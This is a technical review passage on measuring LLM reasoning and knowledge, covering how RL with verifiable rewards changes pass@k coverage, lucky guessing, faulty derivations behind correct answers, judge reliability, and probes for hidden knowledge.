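Developers often improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts problems, a program marks each attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured coverage before and after training Qwen2.5-7B in this way on olympiad mathematics. If we treat a single sample as the final answer, the gap is coverage minus the accuracy in the first row:

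| Samples | Coverage before | Coverage after | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 47.6 | 35.7 |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 58.9 | 43.2 |

Training more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer. At 256 samples the gap shrank by 15.7 points, but the share of problems with no right answer among the samples hardly changed, from 30.9% to 31.7%. The model had become more likely to give right answers it could already produce. This helps anyone who asks only once, but the narrower gap isn't evidence that the model can solve more problems.

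The small fall in coverage at 256 samples is weak evidence by itself. It is about the size of the usual variation between training runs, and on an easier set of problems coverage rose slightly, from 96.2% to 97.2%. However, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which trained models also did better than their original versions with one sample but worse with many.

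Zhou suggests that training can erase approaches that work only rarely. The training method compares attempts at each problem in groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns little from a group with no successes. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare successful approach may disappear before it is rewarded.

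Zhou tested this on problems that the original model solved less than 10% of the time but had more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. Coverage on these problems fell by 39 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because the published counts are inconsistent. The number of problems that went from solved to unsolved is given as an average of 654 for this group, but only 201 for all problems.

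Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the trade-off mathematically by assuming that a model has a fixed set of strategies and that training changes how often it uses each one. Suppose strategy A always solves seven problems out of ten, and strategy B always solves the other three. A model that uses each strategy half the time has an accuracy of 50% and, with eight attempts, a coverage of 99.6%. If training makes it use A 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 66%, but coverage falls to 87.1% because the model now has only a 57% chance of trying B at least once. The gap falls from 49.6 to 21.1 points, although the model has learned no new strategy.

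Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any change that raises average accuracy must make at least one problem harder for the model. Average coverage doesn't have to fall, but Liu proves that it will, with enough attempts, if the problems that were hardest for the original model depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. A strategy that works on almost every problem can avoid the trade-off. The proof also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't show whether training ever teaches a new one.

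The trade-off doesn't appear in every experiment. Zhou tried a version of training that kept the model close to its original behaviour on any problem where eight trial attempts had all failed. Single-sample accuracy rose to 29.0% and coverage at 256 samples to 73.0%, both higher than in the original model or with ordinary training. Coverage might still fall behind beyond 256 attempts. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) also mentions work in which reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, and concludes that the result depends on details of training and evaluation.

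## Checking whether a correct candidate shows knowledge

An adjudication failure suggests that the model had the right answer and misjudged it. But the model may have guessed the answer, reached it by faulty reasoning, or written it in a form that the selection rule couldn't use. Checking for these problems can greatly change the apparent rate of adjudication failure.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions and picks a letter at random on every attempt. A majority vote over its attempts is right a quarter of the time, because the votes contain no information. Coverage, however, rises quickly:

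| Guesses per question | Coverage | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 25% | 18.8 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 25% | 43.4 |
| 8 | 90.0% | 25% | 65.0 |
| 16 | 99.0% | 25% | 74.0 |

With eight guesses, the final answer is wrong on 75% of the questions, and for most of those (65% of all questions) the right letter is among the guesses. The reasoning gap would count these errors as poor judgement, although they come entirely from ignorance.

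Guessing can also work on questions without answer options. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of guesses that is the same for every question. The list ranks the answers in the training set of MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, from most to least common, and begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5. The paper then measures how often the first k entries include the right answer across 128 test problems.

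With 1,000 entries, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Yona and colleagues also tried a mixture in which a model makes ten real attempts and the list supplies the rest:

| Model | Attempts | Model only | Ten from the model, rest from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
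| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The table is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the later samples were guesses. On its fiftieth attempt, a model might work out an answer that is also on the list. The comparison also favours the list in one way, because the list's entries are all different, while a model often repeats answers.

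All eight Pythia models, the weakest tested, covered fewer problems than the list did with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of these problems on a single attempt and 57% with 10,000 attempts. Given the list's results, that increase may not reflect much hidden ability. Yona and colleagues read ten responses in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, the model wrote that 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which was the right answer.

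On factual questions, such as which position a footballer plays, the list overtook every model tested after enough attempts. It did best on question types with few possible answers. One type had 52 different answers in the training set, while another had 9,608.

Yona and colleagues correct for guessing by rescaling coverage:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage)

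For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 1,000 attempts, this is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%. For the Pythia models it is negative.

### Making guesses count for less

Later work deals with guessing in other ways. The simplest is to leave multiple-choice tests out of coverage measurements, as *INFUSER* (2026) does. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) uses reliability thresholds like those described earlier. To exclude guesses, the threshold must be well above the success rate of guessing. A threshold of 10% would remove few lucky guesses on a four-option test, because a guesser succeeds 25% of the time.

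*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a model repeatedly chooses the right answer across versions of a question with altered options. With five options and ten versions, a random guesser would get all ten right about once in ten million tries, and at least six right about 0.6% of the time.

Another method is to make each guess less likely to succeed. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the options from several questions into one shared list. With five four-option questions, the model chooses from 20 options for each question, so its chance of guessing a particular answer falls from 25% to 5%. Eight random guesses at one question would then include the right answer about 34% of the time, down from 90%. A model that recognises the right answer should still choose it, but one that relied on ruling out three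 implausible options may now fail.

All these corrections lower coverage on questions where the model was guessing, which usually lowers the apparent rate of adjudication failure. They reclassify the affected errors as retrieval failures, which better describes a model that doesn't know the answer. However, researchers have to look at the reasoning to identify which right answers were lucky, because a correction for guessing can't do that.

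### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In their geometry study, Yue and Qu checked whether the derivations behind the right numbers were sound. They took 300 of their 441 problems and found 195 for which at least one of the 16 samples gave the right number. For each of these problems, they took the largest group of samples that agreed on the right number and chose the complete derivation that the verifier had scored highest. They also chose one high-scoring derivation that led to a wrong number.

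GPT-5.4 then acted as a critic. It graded each derivation separately, without the answer key, the verifier's score or the competing derivation. Its instructions were to check each step against the given facts and find the first one they didn't support, not to solve the problem again. These were its verdicts:

| Derivation's final number | Supported | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 181 | 2 |
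| Wrong | 0 | 195 | 0 |

Only 6% of the derivations that reached the right answer passed. The most common faults were relations the model had invented, such as two lines being parallel, and theorems applied without establishing their conditions. Arithmetic slips were less common.

The 6% comes from a sample of one right-answer derivation per problem, so it doesn't describe all the right-answer derivations in the study. A problem with ten right answers counted the same as a problem with one. The choice of derivation also depended on a verifier trained to predict whether an answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound. Other derivations for the same problem might have had better or worse reasoning.

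The critic may also have been too strict. About 12% of its refutations depended on facts that the written description didn't settle, such as the order of points on a circle. If the same share applies to the right-answer derivations, and all those refutations were mistaken, the number of supported derivations would rise from 12 to about 34 of the 195.

Yue and Qu had a second model review 34 verdicts, and it agreed with 33. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 they checked, but these included all 12 "supported" verdicts and only eight refutations. Agreement on all eight is compatible with an error rate of up to about a third among the refutations. Even at that rate, most of the derivations that reached the right answer would be faulty.

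In many of the geometry study's adjudication failures, the selector may therefore have had a good reason to pass over the correct number, such as a derivation that relied on an invented pair of parallel lines. But a faulty derivation doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because the model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

### How common is this in other subjects?

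The geometry derivations came from a 7B model on problems that were very hard for it. Stronger models can do much better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 154 solutions in which three frontier models answered difficult physics questions correctly. They found that 24 contained an error, but only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

*Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow a set of rules for logical negation. On some questions, a simpler method that ignores part of the rules also gives the right answer. Three frontier models used the required reasoning for nearly all their right answers, but a Qwen model used it for only one of 23, and Llama 3 for none of 25.

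How strongly a right answer indicates knowledge also depends on the problem's difficulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school mathematics problems with steps that a program can check. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of right answers at depth 15, 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. A right answer is therefore weakest as evidence on the hardest problems, where single attempts fail most often and researchers have most reason to sample repeatedly.

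Models are also more likely to guess on hard problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how likely a model is to succeed if it restarts from different points in its reasoning. On contest problems, this likelihood more often jumped near the end for models without special training in reasoning. This fits the finding that these models often guessed the answers to very difficult problems, sometimes without using the reasoning they had just written.

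### Can a judge model remove faulty reasoning?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter form of coverage called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning. A sample counts only if its answer is right and a judge model approves its reasoning. The coverage formula stays the same, except that r becomes the number of samples that meet both conditions.

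Suppose that three of 16 samples are right and the judge approves the reasoning in one of them. Ordinary coverage at four samples is 1 − 715/1,820, or 61%. The stricter version, which counts only the approved sample, is 1 − 1,365/1,820, or 25%.

The measure depends on the judge noticing faulty reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in controlled ways. In one version they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In another they changed only the final answer, and in a third they replaced the answer's value with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared. These are the shares that each judge accepted:

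| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer's value throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the reasoning. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly rejected a solution when its final answer disagreed with the steps before it, but they were more lenient when the steps reached the same wrong answer. R1-distill, the judge that the original measure uses, accepted most of the wrong answers in both cases.

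Some of the changed numbers may have been harmless, since Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on them. But deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

These judges are therefore poor at filtering out faulty reasoning. With 64 samples, requiring their approval lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for newer ones. The smaller drop for newer models might partly reflect better reasoning, since the main judge approved 94.8% of their right answers and 61.6% of the older models'. It also reflects the large number of samples, because a newer model often gave dozens of right answers to a problem, and the problem stayed covered if the judge approved just one.

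GPT-5.4 was far stricter in the geometry study, but its verdicts were little help in choosing between answers. It gave the derivation of the right answer the better verdict in 16 pairs and the worse one in two. In the other 177 pairs it gave both derivations the same verdict, nearly always a refutation.

Counting correct answers only when their reasoning is sound removes unsupported answers from coverage, which usually lowers the apparent rate of adjudication failure. How much it falls depends on the judge, so Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how a judge responds to deliberate errors before anyone relies on its scores.

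### Right answers the selector can't use

A system can also lose a right answer because of how the model wrote it. Ma and colleagues studied this in *Correct but Unselectable*, using systems built from small models. In their main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the candidates, and another copy, trained on school mathematics, chose among them. Some candidates stopped before reaching an answer. Others gave a number where the test required an option letter, or repeated parts of the instructions.

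Ma and colleagues define selectable coverage as the share of questions for which the pool contains a right answer that is readable, in the required form and free of distracting leftover text. They then split the gap into three terms:

gap = (coverage − h) + h(1 − q) − r

Here h is selectable coverage, and q is how often the system answers correctly when a usable right answer is available. r is the share of all questions the system gets right even though no right candidate passed the usability check.

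For example, imagine 100 questions. The pool contains a right answer for 50 of them, and that answer is usable for 35. The system gets 25 of those 35 right, and it also gets two questions right where the answer seemed unusable. It therefore answers 27 correctly, and the gap of 23 points is made up as follows:

- 15 points come from right answers in an unusable form (50 − 35).
- 10 points come from usable right answers that the system didn't choose (35 − 25).
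- The two unexpected successes reduce the gap by 2 points.

Only the 10 points clearly reflect a failure to choose well. Ma and colleagues don't report selectable coverage for their own tests, so we can't divide their gaps this way.

The formula also doesn't account for right answers that the scoring program can't read. Ma and colleagues leave these out of coverage, so they look like retrieval failures. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with questions from many subjects, a program that looked for numbers found the right answer in 3.7% of the pools, while one that looked for option letters found it in 40.7% of the same pools. Changing the program also raised accuracy from 1.0% to 23.6% and the gap from 2.7 to 17.1 points, although the model's answers were the same. Almasoud's keyword search could have missed correct diagnoses for a similar reason.

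### Repairing the candidates

Ma and colleagues tried to fix these problems without changing the selector. Their system completed unfinished attempts, converted answers to the required form, and removed duplicates and leftover text. These are the results on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier:

| Test | Candidates | Coverage | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
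|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Original | 19.2% | 5.6% | 13.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Repaired | 45.5% | 19.2% | 26.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Original | 40.7% | 23.6% | 17.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Repaired | 47.7% | 22.8% | 24.9 |

On GPQA, accuracy more than tripled and the conversion rate rose from 29% to 42%, yet the gap nearly doubled. Someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the system's judgement had got worse. Some of the extra coverage may have come from new answers, because the repair step generated four more completions for each question.

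On MMLU-Pro, coverage rose but accuracy fell slightly. To investigate, Ma and colleagues selected answers by majority vote, and accuracy fell more, from 21.2% to 18.5%. Repair added a right answer to 1,620 pools that lacked one, but the vote chose it in only 261 of them. Another 784 pools lost their right answer. In the 4,116 pools that had a right answer both before and after repair, the vote chose it 57.3% of the time before and 47.7% after. Making candidates readable can therefore also give wrong answers more votes.

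When Ma and colleagues used selectors trained on multiple-choice questions, repair instead raised average accuracy on most of MMLU-Pro from 26.4% to 27.8%.

Small changes in wording can also affect the choice. When Ma and colleagues changed only the label in front of the chosen letter, from "Final answer" to "Option", 9.9% of the selections they tested changed, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Such problems are probably less common in larger models, which follow formatting instructions better.

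### When readable answers are mostly guesses

Even a readable right answer may be a guess. In the earlier example, one of the five readable attempts gave the right answer, J, but the majority vote went to A. Because the selector could read the J, the formula would count this as a failure to choose a usable answer. But the question had at least ten options, and five random guesses among ten options would include the right one 41% of the time.

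The same problem affects a whole set of results on GPQA. Ma and colleagues generated new candidates and compared repair with constrained decoding, which restricts the words a model can write so that its answer takes the required form:

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.7% | 17.2% | 3.5 |
| Repair | 51.0% | 23.2% | 27.8 |
| Constrained decoding | 75.3% | 29.8% | 45.5 |
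| Both | 81.8% | 28.8% | 53.0 |

The two methods together raised the gap from 3.5 to 53.0 points. Most of the correct letters in these pools could be guesses, so the larger gap doesn't show that the model knew the answers to most of these questions or that a better selector could find them. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best accuracy here, 29.8% on 198 questions, has a 95% interval from about 23% to 36%, so it could be no better than chance. Eight random guesses per question would produce 90% coverage and a gap of 65 points.

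It makes sense to deal with the form of the answers first, because a candidate has to be readable before anyone can assess it. This often raises coverage, and some apparent retrieval failures become apparent adjudication failures. Comparing the result with a guessing baseline can then show that missing knowledge better explains many of those errors. Checking the reasoning removes more of the apparent adjudication failures, as long as the final answers must meet the same standard.

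## Testing for knowledge the model holds but does not produce

A log without the right answer doesn't show whether the model had stored it, so researchers have to test the model again. These tests suggest that strong models hold many facts they don't produce when someone asks plainly.

### Asking for each fact separately

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked language models questions that combine two facts, and also asked for each fact separately. For example, answering "Who sang in the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" requires knowing the band (Oasis) and who sang in it (Liam Gallagher). Their measure, the compositionality gap, is how often a model gets the parts right but the combined question wrong. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes their main result, that the gap in GPT-3 didn't shrink as the model grew. Larger versions improved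 faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

This can lead to a different conclusion than searching the log does. Suppose the model names the wrong singer and its log mentions neither Oasis nor Gallagher. The log search would count this as a retrieval failure, but the separate questions might show that the model can supply both facts. The reasoning gap depends on whether the final answer appears while the model works on the original question, whereas the compositionality gap depends on what the model can produce when asked the simpler questions separately.

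However, the separate questions help the model, because the second one names Oasis, which the model has to work out in the combined question. A model that fails the combined question might be bad at combining facts, or it might not connect the Boardwalk to Oasis when the question is worded that way.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on two-step questions in multiple languages. In up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts correctly but got the whole question wrong. One remedy is to prompt the model to ask and answer its own follow-up questions, sometimes with a search engine. According to the survey, this scored a few points higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting.

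The method only works for questions that break into parts. "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" depends on a single fact, so testing whether the model holds that fact requires asking different questions about it.

### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact has ten questions:

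- Two questions test encoding, meaning whether the model has stored the fact. The model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing name.
- Four questions test knowledge, without the Wikipedia text. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist and two "reverse" questions ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.
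- Four more are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a judge model marked the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either encoding test, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean reasoning before the answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, and knowledge both with and without it.

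This gives each fact one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
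| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models in the study encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't know directly. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of 33.7 points, or 64%. Thinking recovered no more than about 20% of the facts that a model didn't encode, as we would expect if it mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored.

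A missing answer is therefore stronger evidence of missing knowledge in some models than in others. About three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 failed to produce even with thinking were encoded, compared with 13% for Gemma3-1B, a very small model. These proportions may not hold for facts outside Wikipedia, which probably features heavily in the models' training. A model may have stored much less about a rare disease, for example.

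The profiles also depend only on final answers. If a model wrote "Bobby Paterson" in its trace and then gave another name, the fact could count as a recall failure, although the error would count as an adjudication failure in a log search. Searching the traces for the right answer would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

### Could the model have worked it out from the context?

The encoding test assumes that a model that completes the Wikipedia text has stored the fact. But these texts average 116 words and contain many clues. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's city, style, the year it formed and the names of the other three members. A model might infer the bassist from these clues without having stored the fact.

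To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess, made sure the answer didn't appear in the text, and turned thinking off. Even with a much stricter pass mark of 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but a model that could reliably infer an answer would also pass the stricter test.

Gemma3-1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the text doesn't make the answers obvious to every model. But a larger model is better at inferring answers from the text as well as at storing facts. A better check would be to run the same test on facts that first appeared after a model's training ended. If GPT-5 completed many of those passages correctly, the encoding rate would overstate how many facts it had stored.

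The pass rules also explain some of the difference between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The share of stored facts that seem inaccessible is therefore 17%, 26% or 35%, depending on which questions we count. A log normally records the answer to one question, so 17% and 26% are fairer comparisons than 35%.

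### Why thinking helps with a single fact

It's not obvious why reasoning should help with a question that doesn't need to be worked out in steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations, using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off.

The first explanation was that a longer trace gives the model more computation, whatever the trace contains. They replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from switching reasoning on. Repetition stopped helping beyond a certain length, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and never worked as well as real reasoning.

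The second explanation was that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in the traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. A short list of these facts recovered most of the improvement in coverage. But recalling facts can also mislead a model, because traces with invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

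The first experiment is further evidence that a trace may not show how a model reached its answer. The amount of reasoning also affects which errors look like missing knowledge. With up to 100 attempts per question, Qwen3-32B's coverage nearly doubled in some comparisons when reasoning was on, although its stored knowledge was the same.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

Most of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one.

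Another possible explanation is that the model passes the reverse question by using the connection in its original direction, from band to bassist. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether the name matches. It would then hold enough information to confirm the answer, but might still be unable to recall the band from Bobby Paterson's name alone.

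Diagnosis may present the same difficulty. A doctor has to identify a disease from its symptoms, but medical reference works usually list symptoms under the disease's name. A model might accurately describe a rare disease when given its name, yet never mention it when working on a patient's case. The log would show this as a retrieval failure, but adding medical facts might not fix it.

Obscure facts show a similar pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

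*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recognition and recall in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. When the model failed a fill-in-the-blank question, it still answered the matching multiple-choice question correctly 37.8% of the time. Some of those correct answers could be guesses. The researchers tested four versions of each question, with the right answer in different positions, but they don't state how they combined the results. If each version had four options and counted separately, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the model might have recognised only about 17% of the answers. If the model had to answer all four versions correctly, guessing would account for almost none of the 37.8%.

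The tests also included questions that require a model to apply its knowledge. For 13.3% of the items that Qwen3-4B failed, it could recall all the related facts that were tested. For 29.1%, it could neither recall nor recognise those facts.

Jiang and colleagues tried choosing training to suit the model's problem, and measured the results with a test based on a company's internal safety documents. The model scored 53.75 after training aimed at its weak areas, and 58.92 when the choice of training also took account of whether it could recognise, recall and use the knowledge. It scored only 39.00 when they assessed this once, without updating the assessment, because each round of training changed what the model needed next.

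### Ranking answers the model never gives

A more direct approach is to give the model a list of possible answers and measure how highly it rates each one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question in this way. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and calculate:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

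The paper uses external and internal scores to rank a model's answers. External scores depend on the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write an answer, or to call the answer true when asked. Internal scores use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, estimates whether an answer is correct. If the internal score ranks answers better than any external score, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

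One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
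| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by the probability that Gemma writes them, in five when scored by the probability that Gemma calls them true, and in all eight when scored by the probe. Gemma would usually answer "BMW", even though its activations contain enough information to rank both correct answers above the incorrect ones.

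Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The probe beat every external score for all three open models they tested, by an average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. These percentages are relative differences in score, so an improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. They don't measure how many more facts the models hold.

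The most surprising cases were correct answers that a model never produced. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to these samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. This fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

So even 1,000 samples can miss a fact the model has stored. But that 9% of questions is only about a sixth of those for which no sample was right. For the rest, the probe found no equally clear sign that the model knew the answer, and many of those facts may have been missing from these fairly small models.

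The same experiment shows that a right answer among the samples can be poor evidence that the model knows it. At least one sample was right for 44.3% of the questions, but the answer with the highest probe score was right for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers the probe did not rank first were guesses.

### What activations can and cannot establish

A probe could give misleading results by learning the answers itself. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training their probe on separate questions and removing overlaps with the test. When the probe succeeds on new facts, the activations must contain some information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

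This doesn't mean that the model uses that information when it writes an answer. The probe is also given each candidate answer alongside the question, so its success is closer to recognition than to recall. "Volvo Buses" may produce a distinctive pattern of activations when the model reads it, even if the question alone would not lead the model to write it.

The probe may also have relied on simpler cues. The added answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe may sometimes have ranked an answer higher because it was the fuller or more official name. Adding a wrong answer from the same database and counting how often the probe ranks it first could test this.

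Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also found that activations carry information about whether a model's output is true, which can help detect errors. Detecting an error requires less knowledge than correcting it. A model might be unsure of the answer "BMW" without knowing who makes the bus. Ranking a full list of candidates is a stricter test because the right answer must rank above every wrong one.

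A failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is missing, since another method of reading the activations might find it. Knowledge that seems hidden may also emerge under a different prompt. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three external scores, but asking a different question or having the model reason in writing might have drawn out more knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to express much of its seemingly hidden knowledge, but only in the right context.

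### Training a model to produce what it rarely recalls

If a fact is stored but hard to reach, training on other facts might make it easier to produce. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested this with reinforcement learning on factual questions. The models answered without reasoning and were rewarded only for correct answers. Yang and colleagues removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models couldn't have memorised the test answers during this training.

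Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to where it started. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the results were:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 34.1% |

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question before the training. Of the questions that a model originally got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6–13% of those with none.

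Those last answers may only have been rare, since an answer that comes up 1% of the time will be missing from 128 samples in about 28% of cases. Some of the repairs could also be good guesses, especially where a question has only a few plausible answers. But guessing is a less convincing explanation for the answers that appeared several times and became reliable after training on other facts.

Coverage also suggests that the training mostly improved access to existing knowledge. The trained models got about as many questions right with one or two attempts as the originals did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, most of the difference disappeared. Majority voting among the original models' answers helped only slightly.

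The most useful training questions were those whose answers had never appeared in the 128 samples. Training on these alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. With repeated attempts, a model occasionally got one right, and the reward made that answer more likely.

Training a model by rewarding right answers can't work if it almost never produces them. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the three models started with accuracies of 3.6–5.4% and made no real progress. Either they had not stored most of those facts, or they produced them too rarely for training to reward, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

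## Supplying the missing fact and asking again

To test whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks a fact, researchers ask the same question with and without that fact in the prompt. A wrong answer that becomes right when the fact is supplied suggests that the model didn't know it, while one that stays wrong suggests that the model has trouble using it. Because the test compares only answers, it works even when developers hide the model's reasoning. But the result depends on exactly what the researchers supply, and some studies have supplied much more than the missing fact.

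### Australian medical rules, with and without the text

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, used this method on 142 questions about rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each of 28 models answered every question "blind", with no help, and again with the clause that contained the relevant rule. A program compared the answers with a key. Each pair of answers has four possible outcomes:

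| Blind | With the clause | Epstein's name for it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | 2,607 | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right | Recall failure | 684 | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning failure | 81 | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Distracted | 26 | 0.8% |

Recall failures made up 86% of the 791 pairs with at least one wrong answer (95% interval: 78% to 94%). These counts leave out questions that a model declined to answer blind and some that didn't suit the method.

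The clause raised accuracy by 19.4 points, which is the share of recall failures minus the share of distracted pairs. Like the reasoning gap, this is a net figure, so the four outcomes are more informative.

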